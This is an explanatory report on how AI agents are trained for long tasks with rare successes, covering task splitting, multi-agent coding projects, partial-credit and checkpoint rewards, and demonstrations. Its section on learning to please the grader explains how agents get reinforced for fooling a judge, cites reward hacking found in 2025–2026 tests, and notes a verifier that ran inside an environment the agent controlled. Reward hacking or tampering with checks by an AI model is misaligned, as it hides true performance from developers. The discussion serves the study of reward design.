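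But two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents succeed. If the original authors would accept 30% of the agents' papers, two rejections in a row would still happen about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. They acknowledge that this could influence their work, and included collaborators with other views.

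Using expert judgement as a training reward would take a great deal of expert time. First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each. The AppWorld training run by Pu and colleagues used 259,200 attempts, so assigning two referees to each would require more than half a million reports.

Experts can also make mistakes that training would reinforce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If a developer rewarded expert approval, the agent could learn to produce such work. More attempts would also produce more false successes, where a paper is approved because of an error nobody noticed.

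Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress where a program can measure success, such as making existing AI systems cheaper and faster to run. They doubt that this work alone will lead to explosive progress, because even if AI speeds up the measurable parts of research a hundredfold, the whole project speeds up only a little when other parts take most of the time.

Choosing the question may be one of those other parts. Bloom chose the Erdős problems, the original authors supplied the questions for the shadow evaluations, and the alignment agents' goals came from public benchmarks. All three studies therefore test whether AI can answer questions that someone else thought worth asking.

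OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pre-training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that the division of work between people and AI is changing.

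### Experiments in the physical world

In laboratory science, every check involves a wait. In OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, describes researchers using models to interpret complex data and speed up experimental work. The models help with parts of a study that people run. An agent that ran the whole study would also have to choose the experiment, get a laboratory to carry it out and decide what to do if the result was unclear.

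Some experiments give a useful score every time. A chemist trying to increase a reaction's yield can measure it after each attempt, and can tell whether a change helped even when the yield is still poor. Only experiments with a rare success at the end, such as a search for a compound that cures a disease, have a sparse reward, though researchers can sometimes use earlier measurements as a guide.

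The wait limits training in both cases. Pu and colleagues updated their AppWorld agent 90 times, and each update needed fresh attempts by the latest version of the model. If every attempt included a two-week experiment, 90 updates would take about three and a half years. Running a thousand experiments at once would not shorten the two-week wait for each update. A good simulation would remove the delay, but the agent would learn what works in the simulation, which may differ from what works in the laboratory.

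Physical experiments are also noisy, and noise does more damage when success is rare. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 1% are right, with an experiment that detects every correct idea but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. The experiment will yield 10 true successes and about 50 false ones, so about five out of six rewards will go to wrong ideas. If 30% of the ideas were right, only about one reward in ten would be false. A Lean proof checker has almost no false positives, so even a very rare success is worth learning from.

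If the errors are independent, repeating each positive experiment cuts the 50 false successes to two or three and keeps all 10 true ones. But the agent then waits twice as long for a reliable reward, and a fault in the method can produce the same wrong answer both times.

A published discovery doesn't show the pass rate of the agent that helped make it, for the reason Tao gave about mathematics. To measure that rate, researchers would have to choose a set of laboratory questions in advance, let agents work on all of them and report every failure. They would also have to record who chose each question and how often a person stepped in, because an agent given a promising question and regular corrections has a much easier task.

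## Can a long task be split into parts that succeed often enough?

A team writing a program with forty parts builds one part, tests it and fixes it before starting the next. An agent that works this way never has to get forty parts right in a row, so a low pass rate on the whole task matters much less.

### What splitting saves

Suppose a task has n parts, an agent gets each part right with probability p, and each part has a check that lets the agent retry it alone. One part takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole task takes

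n / p

part-attempts. For forty parts at 80%, that is 50. If the only check is on the finished program, a success takes about 7,500 full attempts of forty parts each, or 300,000 part-attempts. When a full attempt lasts eight hours, each part takes 12 minutes, and the cost of one success falls from 60,000 agent-hours to 10.

Checking each part separately also makes the number of part-attempts grow much more slowly with length. Going from forty parts to eighty raises it from 50 to 100 with separate checks, but from 300,000 to about 4.5 billion without them. Training on the parts is easier too, because a group of 16 attempts at one part contains both passes and failures 97% of the time, compared with 0.21% for the whole forty-part program.

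These savings depend on three conditions:

1. Somebody knows the right split.
2. Each part has its own check.
3. Parts that pass their checks also work together.

Modest failures of the second or third condition can undo much of the gain. If the checks wrongly accept 5% of faulty parts, about 1.2% of the accepted parts are faulty, and the whole program works 61% of the time. If they accept 25% of faulty parts, it works only 9% of the time. Forty parts also form 780 pairs. If each pair has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a conflict, 46% of programs have no conflicts. If the chance is one in a hundred, only about one program in 2,500 has none. Programmers try to avoid conflicts by designing software so that most parts never interact.

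### Given subgoals and discovered ones

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) split the video game Montezuma's Revenge into subgoals and trained a system with two levels to play it. The top level chose a subgoal, such as reaching a particular object, and the lower level learned which basic actions would get there. The researchers specified the possible subgoals in advance, so the system had to learn how to reach them and in what order, but not which places mattered.

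Later work tried to remove that help. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used edge detection, which finds outlines in an image, to propose places in the game's first room. While the agent practised reaching them, the program stored up to a million recent experiences. It then searched those experiences for unusual states, such as those that gave a reward, and for clusters of similar states. This produced 11 subgoals.

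Such a search can find subgoals only among states the agent has already reached, so it will miss a distant door the agent has never got to. *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery* (2019) conjectures that practice at reaching nearby places broadens the agent's experience enough to find useful subgoals, but its tests covered only a simple set of rooms and the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge. Discovering subgoals is harder than using them because the agent must still explore to find them.

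### A million moves without an error

The most extreme case of splitting so far involves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

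Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The next call started from that position.

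To correct errors, they asked for the same move several times until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong competitor, an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly its error rate on short answers, a run without voting has practically no chance of getting every move right. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

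Voting on one move at a time also keeps the cost down. In a vote on a long series of moves, two answers agree only if every move matches. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at the same error rate, asking for 10,000 moves per call would make the solution more than 10,000 times as expensive.

The formula assumes independent errors, but the model repeatedly made errors at some positions. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

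Meyerson and colleagues call this a test of execution, the ability to follow a plan, because they had defined the steps beforehand and every prompt contained the strategy. The puzzle met all three conditions because the procedure determined where to split the work, the vote checked each move, and the position of the disks contained all the information required for the next call.

The result doesn't show that splitting helps with exploration. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. On a task where nearly every attempt fails, the model may repeat the same wrong answer, and voting would then select it. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents propose how to divide a problem and vote on the proposals. This looked promising for multiplying large numbers, but people have long known how to split a multiplication.

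Giving each call only the current position also has a drawback, because a later call can't detect an earlier one's mistake. *LEAD* (2026) tests one-move calls on Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and describes the general problem as a "no-recovery bottleneck".

### Splitting the record of an attempt

A developer can also split the record of a long attempt without splitting the task. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong* to train a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the results of AI research papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. The record of a full attempt is also longer than the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

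The model first learned from thousands of recorded attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu and colleagues cut each record into overlapping pieces that fit the context window, and began every piece with the task and the part where the agent read the paper. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three stages, with limits of two, four and six hours per attempt. When an attempt reached the limit, it stopped, and another model graded the code against a rubric for the paper.

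The main test was PaperBench, on which agents reproduce 20 papers and earn partial credit.

| Model | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| KLong before training on the split records | 38.6 |
| After training on the split records | 55.9 |
| After the two-hour stage | 57.3 |
| After the four-hour stage | 58.7 |
| After the six-hour stage | 62.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, about ten times as large | 51.3 |
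| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source of the records | 69.8 |

The recorded attempts account for about 17 of the 24 points gained, and reinforcement learning added nearly seven more. No run in the comparison used a six-hour limit from the start, so the later stages may have helped because of the longer limit or because they gave the model more training.

The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller on other benchmarks:

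- On SWE-bench Verified, the number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500.
- On a hard set of command-line tasks, it rose from 7 to 8 out of 48.
- On a set of security tasks, it rose from 15 to 23 out of 300.
- On 22 machine-learning competitions, the model beat the median entrant in six instead of five, but did worse in some where it had done well before.

Differences this small could be chance.

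KLong's pieces don't meet the conditions for the n/p saving, because Liu and colleagues cut the records to fit the context window, and no piece is a subtask with its own test. Cutting the records makes it practical to train on long attempts, but the reward for an unfinished attempt comes from the rubric.

### Many agents, one program

In 2026, several companies tried splitting real software projects among many agents. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that "the right division of work isn't obvious at the start" of a large project.

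Cursor first let agents with equal roles choose their own tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Twenty agents soon slowed to the speed of one to three agents, because most were waiting for the lock. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a hierarchy that worked better. A root planner was responsible for the whole project but wrote no code. It divided the project among subplanners, which could divide their shares again. Each worker completed one task in its own copy of the code and reported back to the planner. The system ran for a week without human intervention, made up to 1,000 changes an hour, and produced more than a million lines of code.

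Combining the agents' work caused several failures. Cursor had added an agent to check and merge the workers' output, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. When Cursor required the code to be completely correct after every change, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors, which Lin thinks agents should fix before a release.

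The planning agents decided how to divide the work, but people wrote and revised the specification. Lin blames the original instructions for the first version's structure, which couldn't grow into a full browser. A later specification listed software libraries that the agents must not use. Lin reports no test score for the browser, so it is hard to judge how well the parts fitted together.

Cursor's next project had a much clearer target: building SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the old system with a new one on this task. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. All four versions of the new system passed 100% of a test suite that the agents didn't know existed, with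 millions of database queries. The old system got stuck in merge conflicts, where agents' changes to the same code clashed.

In the new system, two planners could unknowingly build the same thing in different ways, a problem Cursor calls "split-brain design". To deal with this, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checked the links between those documents and the code. A separate agent settled merge conflicts.

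This experiment is the best evidence that planning agents can divide a large program well, but Cursor ran it and sells such agents. The models had probably learned a good deal about SQLite in pre-training, and its manual describes the finished program in detail. A planner for a new kind of program would have neither advantage.

In another large build, the tests determined how the work was split. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The project produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It had no planning agent. Each agent usually chose the next obvious problem, and the agents could work separately as long as many tests were failing for different reasons.

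This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Carlini calls it "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. He wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, and the program could narrow it down. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

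So a person had to find the split when the agents couldn't, and he needed a working compiler to do it. Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked on its own. Near the end of the project, new features also frequently broke old ones, despite stricter automatic tests.

### When splitting makes things worse

These projects did not include a comparison with a single agent given the same resources. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, testing three coding agents on 354 tasks. Each agent did every task twice under the same time limit, once with the option to create sub-agents and once without.

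Allowing sub-agents changed the share of completed tasks by −11.9 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31. The effect also depended on the type of task. On 26 projects built from a written specification, Codex completed 15 with sub-agents and 9 without. On 100 short repair tasks, where there was little to divide, sub-agents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59%.

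On 50 ProgramBench tasks, no agent fully rebuilt a program, with or without sub-agents. Most of Claude Code's and Kimi Code's runs lasted about 40 minutes, far less than the six hours the original benchmark allowed, so the time limit partly explains why none succeeded.

In one of those runs, Kimi Code tried to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The work split naturally because seqtk consists of separate commands, and agents could check each one against the original program. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for them all to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task was limited to 40 minutes. Only two sub-agents reported back in time, and the main agent never combined or tested the results. The submitted program passed 92 of 440 tests.

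Agents also interfere with each other when they are not under time pressure. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) cites a test in which two agents working separately on Django, a web-development framework, interfered with each other on most tasks. *AECP* (2026) summarises three causes of such failures from earlier research: an agent ignores a change its partner has announced, fails to make a change it promised, or never shares information the other needs. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that the main issue is how agents isolate, combine and check their work, and borrows methods that human programmers use for this.

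### Which tasks meet the conditions

| Task | Is the right split known? | Does each part have a check? | Do passing parts work together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of a program with existing tests | Yes, file by file | Yes, the compiler and tests | Usually, and the full test suite finds most exceptions |
| Well-documented program, such as SQLite | Largely | Tests or a program to compare with | Often, after repairs |
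| Program rebuilt from its behaviour | Partly | Comparison with the original | Not reliably so far |
| Long office workflow | Often | Only where somebody has written one | An early mistake can spoil later steps |
| Open mathematical problem | No | Yes, a proof checker | Yes, if the smaller results imply the theorem |
| New product | Partly | For the code, but not for what customers need | Users may find out only after release |
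| Open-ended research | No | Rarely | Often unclear until experts review the whole |

Translations such as the Bun project meet the conditions best, and well-documented programs come close. Office workflows could meet them if developers wrote reliable checks for each stage. Splitting helps least on open mathematical problems because, as Litt observed, the right intermediate results are often harder to find than to prove.

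Even when workers have frequent checks, a planner may not learn whether it split the work well until the whole project succeeds or fails. Training a planner on complete projects would then make the reward sparse again, and 128 attempts at the cost of Carlini's compiler would come to about $2.5 million. Such training may not be necessary, though. Lin writes that the models in the browser project had not been explicitly trained to work in a hierarchy of planners and workers, yet they worked that way well enough for the project to keep progressing for a week.

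## Can partial-credit graders supply the missing signal?

A partial-credit grader gives an agent credit for the parts of a task it gets right, without splitting the task into parts the agent can retry. A program with 39 of its 40 parts working earns 39/40 instead of 0. The grader may be a test suite, a rubric (a list of requirements) or a model that judges the work.

Partial credit restores the training signal that is lost when success is rare. If each part works 80% of the time, independently of the others, most attempts get between 29 and 35 parts right. Sixteen attempts will practically never all earn the same score, so practically every group gives the training algorithm different scores to compare. With a pass-or-fail check on the finished program, only about one group in 470 does. But partial credit trains the model to get more parts right, which is not quite the same as training it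 to finish the program.

### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

In the boat-racing game, bonus items reappeared after a while, so circling to collect them earned more points than completing the course.

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, add this bonus to the ordinary reward:

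F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes a later reward count for less than an immediate one. By the theorem, a bonus of this form never changes which policy (way of choosing actions) is best. Any other bonus makes a wrong policy score highest in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others.

The proof adds up the bonuses over an attempt. If γ is 1 and the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the total is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, every attempt from the same start receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonuses don't change how the attempts rank. A boat that returns to the same state gets no net bonus, because it loses on leaving whatever it gained on arriving.

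A safe bonus doesn't help GRPO in its usual form, which uses only each attempt's total reward, because the bonus adds the same amount to every total. When all sixteen attempts fail, their scores are still equal and the model learns nothing. The bonus can help an algorithm that credits individual moves, because it rewards a promising move immediately. But for a program with thirty-nine working parts to get a higher total than an empty file, the grader has to let failed attempts keep their points, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the bonus leaves the goal unchanged.

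### Checkpoints from one solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, let failed attempts keep their points and protect the goal in another way. Their method needs one reference solution for each task. A language model turns that solution into a list of checkpoints, ending with the final answer, and records which checkpoints depend on which. During training, a judging model reads the attempt up to the end of each segment and counts the checkpoints reached so far. If that count is φ_k after segment k, the segment earns

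r_k = φ_k − φ_(k−1)

One of their word problems asks how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. Most of the text describes owls, koalas and kangaroos in other places. The solution needs only the facts that Pine Ridge has 4 eagles and Beverly Forest has 4 more eagles than Pine Ridge. The checkpoints are the 4 eagles in Pine Ridge, the 8 eagles in Beverly Forest, the total of 8 animals and the final answer. An attempt that finds the 4 eagles but is then distracted by the irrelevant animals earns one point out of four.

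Simply counting checkpoints would penalise a model that skipped some by finding a better route. Fu and colleagues therefore count a checkpoint as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer earns every point.

They prove that if some policy always reaches the goal, the best policies under this reward are the same as under the pass-or-fail reward. Without such a policy, the two rewards can favour different policies. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints. One policy always reaches nine and never finishes, which earns 9 points. Another finishes half the time and otherwise stops after two, which earns 6 on average. If no better policy is within the model's reach, partial credit favours the one that never finishes. A policy that always succeeds is likely to be out of reach on tasks with very low pass rates.

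### How much clearer the signal becomes

Suppose there are n checkpoints, and an attempt reaches each with probability p once it has reached the ones before it that matter. Fu and colleagues calculate how the signal-to-noise ratio of an update changes with n:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio grows or shrinks like |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | p^(n/2) |
| Share of checkpoints, credited to the whole attempt | 1/√n |
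| Checkpoints credited to their own segments, all independent | √n |
| Checkpoints credited to their own segments, each depending on the last | Constant |

The first row is again the square root of the pass rate, since P = pⁿ. At p = 80%, increasing the number of checkpoints from 10 to 40 divides that ratio by about 28. The ratio only halves with credit for the whole attempt. With credit by segment, it doubles if the checkpoints are independent and stays level if they form a chain.

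Crediting the whole attempt is noisier because, in an attempt with thirty good parts and ten bad ones, every action is credited with 0.75, including those that caused the ten errors. The last two rows also depend on the task's structure. If many checkpoints become reachable at once, but only after a long chain is complete, segment credit can do as badly as 1/√n.

Even with a constant ratio for a chain, the model learns the early links first and the later ones gradually. At 80% per link, an attempt reaches about four checkpoints on average however long the chain is, so nearly all the signal concerns the first few. The calculation also gives every checkpoint the same probability. If one step in a proof succeeds once in a million attempts, the checkpoints beyond it supply almost no signal, and training again depends on a rare first success.

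### Results on longer problems

Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems like the one about Beverly Forest at any chosen length. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 400 million tokens with each kind of reward. The table gives the share of problems the model solved after training.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
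| Pass or fail | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of the reference solution after the model's reasoning | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Correctness of each segment, according to a judge | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Checkpoints, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Checkpoints, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the pass-or-fail reward did slightly better than segment credit. Models trained with segment credit solved about five times as many problems at length 16 and about twice as many at length 24. The theory predicts this pattern, but 19% is still a low score, and the table doesn't show how much it would vary between training runs.

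Judging each segment for correctness did badly because a model can keep writing true statements without making progress on the task.

The checkpoints did not work alone, either. Fu and colleagues normally add a reward for a correct final answer to the reward for each segment. When they removed the final-answer reward at length 24, the model solved 6.3% of problems, hardly more than before training. They found that the model learns from this reward to format its answer and finish before the length limit.

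### Problems the model almost never solves

Fu and colleagues ran a harder test on 382 mathematics problems. A slightly larger model had failed each problem in all 16 attempts, but sometimes solved them when given the opening paragraphs of a solution. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at which it never succeeded, and then tested it with a limit of about 16,000.

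| Training | Pass rate | At least one success in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Pass or fail | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Starting some attempts from part of a solution | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Checkpoints | 3.5% | 14.8% |

(Training from partial solutions is a subject of the next section.)

The pass-or-fail reward changed nothing because, on average, only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for learning, compared with about 95% with the checkpoint reward. Fu and colleagues used the checkpoint reward without the final reward in this experiment, so the signal came from partial credit alone.

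A pass rate of 3.5% is poor for a user, but it is just above the 2–3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, so ordinary training on the final answer could now begin. The average may come from a small group of problems, though, with the others still close to zero. The longer test also seems to use the same problems as the training, so it doesn't show that the skill carries over to new ones.

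Training with a limit of 8,000 tokens gave a similar pass rate, 3.9%, but fewer problems had at least one success. The model had begun to guess an answer early and stop. It did not do this at 4,000 tokens, where rushing would not have let it finish. Fu and colleagues conclude that partial credit is least useful at limits where the model can barely finish by hurrying.

Checkpoints had little advantage on a broader set of mathematics problems, which the model could already solve 15.6% of the time. Training with checkpoints gave a pass rate of 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for pass-or-fail training and 46.1% for the likelihood reward. On one competition set, checkpoints gave a lower pass rate than pass-or-fail training.

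All of these tasks are much smaller than a two-day software project. Fu and colleagues list agentic coding as a setting that still needs testing, and note that attempts there may be orders of magnitude longer than the ones used for training.

### One reward for every passing test

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on a larger scale in *T1*, using a different kind of agent task. They trained a model to work at a Linux command line, where it may have to search hundreds of changes for a fault, repair it and prove that the repair works. The model has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. An attempt can include more than 300 commands and responses.

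When they started on their pool of 15,000 tasks, complete successes were too rare to learn from. Each task's verifier reports separately on every assertion, a statement about the result that must be true, such as that a file exists or a program gives the right output. The reward for an attempt that passes P assertions is

r = P / 20

Yang and colleagues base the reward on the number of assertions passed rather than the share, because their harder tasks have more assertions. Passing 10 out of 20 on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 out of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1. The median task has only 4 assertions, so the reward can take only a few values on many tasks.

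Training consisted of up to 110 updates, each based on 512 attempts at different tasks. Because there was only one attempt per task, a second network learned to predict the score, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores showed whether the model had done well.

| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
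| Terminal-Bench Hard, 100 tasks | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, average partial score | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The first two rows count only finished tasks, so the model learned more than how to collect partial credit. In one task, it had to leave only one file, which had to run as both Python and C. The model from the supervised stage wrote a correct file but left a compiled test program beside it, so it failed the check. The final model ran the same test and then deleted the compiled program.

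It is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a different starting model and less stable training software. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched comparison. The 64.0% is also the highest score among the checkpoints they tested on the same benchmark, so it slightly overstates performance.

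Reinforcement learning helped least on the hardest tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the success rate from 58% to 78% for tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 30% to 33% for hard ones. One possible reason is that the training system starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest, which tend to be attempts at hard tasks. A cancelled attempt gets no credit for the work already done.

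Yang and colleagues also say that two variants of the reward failed. One subtracted points for length to keep attempts short, but attempts grew past 50 turns anyway. With the simple count, training attempts grew from about 10 turns to 21 and then stopped growing. The other failed variant appears to be an earlier formula based on the share of assertions passed, under which an unsolved task could earn at most 0.4 and a solved one earned 1.

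### When the model already succeeds

If partial credit helps by replacing missing successes, its benefit should be small where successes are common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the matched comparison that T1 lacks. Its agents plan trips using six search tools, and a plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint, such as the budget and the traveller's preferences. The partial-credit reward adds up the shares of constraints met, with extra points for meeting all of them. In the staged version, training begins with partial credit and ends with the pass-or-fail reward.

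| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Pass or fail | Partial credit | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

With 1,000 test queries, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. Even the smallest model succeeded about 7% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the pass-or-fail reward already provided a usable training signal. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld comparison supports the same conclusion.

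A model trained with partial credit may also do worse on tasks it didn't practise than one trained with pass-or-fail grading. Wu and colleagues tested the largest agent on seven sets of factual questions unrelated to travel. It averaged 36.7% after training with partial credit, 38.7% after pass-or-fail training and 41.9% before either kind of training.

Another approach divides the credit for an attempt more carefully among its steps. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model how a successful attempt ended and ask it how likely each action looks given that ending. Actions that fit the outcome well get more credit. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% in a simulated online shop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on household tasks described in text. But the method multiplies each step's credit by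 the final reward, so every step of a failed attempt still gets zero. This means it can help a model learn more from its existing successes but can't produce the first one.

### Rubrics and judging models

Many long tasks have no test assertions to count. A grader can use a rubric instead, with a model judging which requirements the work has met.

PaperBench, the paper-replication test that Liu and colleagues used for KLong, is the best-known rubric for research. For each paper, its designers at OpenAI worked with an author to divide the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, more than 8,000 across all the papers. A judging model marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these marks. The designers reported an F1 score of 0.83 for their judge against human experts. F1 counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, and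 1 would be perfect agreement.

The best agent in the original 2025 test scored 21%. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 70. Differences in the software around the models may explain part of the rise.

An agent can score 70 without replicating a single paper. In the original test, agents earned most of their credit for writing code and very little for running it and matching the published results. A half-finished replication can't establish whether a paper's results hold up, which is what its readers mainly want to know.

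Trip planning shows the same gap. Before any training, Wu and colleagues' largest model satisfied 56% of the common-sense constraints, but only 0.1% of its plans met every requirement. Those partial scores could have provided a training signal, but they would have been a very poor guide to whether the plans were usable.

Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so Fu and colleagues had a language model write them from the reference solutions. Each rubric has 6 to 12 yes-or-no requirements for a judge to check, and they told the model not to add steps that weren't in the solution. On word problems with known checkpoints, the models they tried recovered 95–97% of them, even at length 24. This is weak evidence about rubrics for research, because a research paper involves far more judgement than a word problem.

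### Learning to please the grader

The main objection to partial credit is that a model learns whatever raises its score. Suppose fifteen honest attempts at a task each earn 0.3, and a sixteenth earns 0.9 by fooling the grader. The average is about 0.34. Subtracting it from each score leaves the trick with +0.56 and each honest attempt with −0.04, so the update pushes the model towards the trick. A grader that scores ordinary work accurately can therefore still be a bad one to train against, because training reinforces attempts that exploit its mistakes.

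Longer rubrics give that search more loopholes to find. If each requirement has a 1% chance of containing a loophole, a rubric with 27 requirements has a 24% chance of containing at least one, and a rubric with 400 almost certainly does. Partial credit also means that a trick earns reward if it gets the judge to wrongly accept just one requirement, whereas under a pass-or-fail check it must get the whole task accepted.

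Tests in 2025 and 2026, including ProgramBench and METR's, found a good deal of reward hacking even without partial credit. The rates varied widely with the model, the task and the definition of cheating. These tests mostly measured models that had already been trained, so they don't show how much partial credit adds to reward hacking.

Defenders of partial credit reply that a well-designed reward can keep agents from collecting points without finishing the task, as long as the final check still determines most of the reward. Under the earlier T1 formula, for example, an agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.4, so it can't outscore one that finishes more than 40% of the time. Switching to the pass-or-fail reward once the agent starts succeeding also removes any lasting reason to collect partial points, although Wu and colleagues' results for the staged reward were mixed.

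The grader also needs an audit. Fu and colleagues gave their model increasingly long pieces of the reference solution and checked whether the judge's score rose with the real success rate. The rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order) was 0.86 with their chosen instructions and 0.77 with a standard rubric prompt. For T1, Yang and colleagues had another model look for leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements and weak verifiers. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, it accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest as borderline. Many tasks then went through repair and a second audit. But an audit before training can miss tricks that the agent discovers later. T1's verifier also ran inside the environment that the agent controlled, with nothing to detect tampering.

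Finally, the grader should reward only checkpoints that the goal requires. A payroll system must calculate tax correctly but doesn't need a particular set of files. When Fu and colleagues gave credit only for reaching checkpoints in the reference solution's order, the pass rate on the near-impossible problems was 0.04%, versus 3.5% with their normal method. Credit for shortcuts helped at the shorter training limit, where the pass rate without it was 2.1%, but made no clear difference at the longer one.

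These safeguards are easiest to apply when somebody already has a solution or a good set of tests. Developers could build such graders for program reconstruction, where the original program is available for comparison, and for office workflows, where the designers know the correct final state. An unsolved Erdős problem has no known solution to take checkpoints from. A judging model could still reward steps that look promising, but nobody can be sure which steps were progress until someone finds a proof.

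## Can demonstrations and partway starts supply the first success?

People have already completed many of the tasks that models almost never complete. Researchers call the record of such a success a demonstration, whether it comes from a person or another model. A developer can use one in four ways:

- Imitation: the model trains to reproduce the demonstration token by token.
- Mid-training: before reinforcement learning, the model trains on a large body of similar successful work, which need not include the task itself.
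- A partway start: the developer restores the environment to a late point in the demonstration, and the model makes its attempts from there.
- A hint: the model starts at the beginning but sees part of the solution along with the task.

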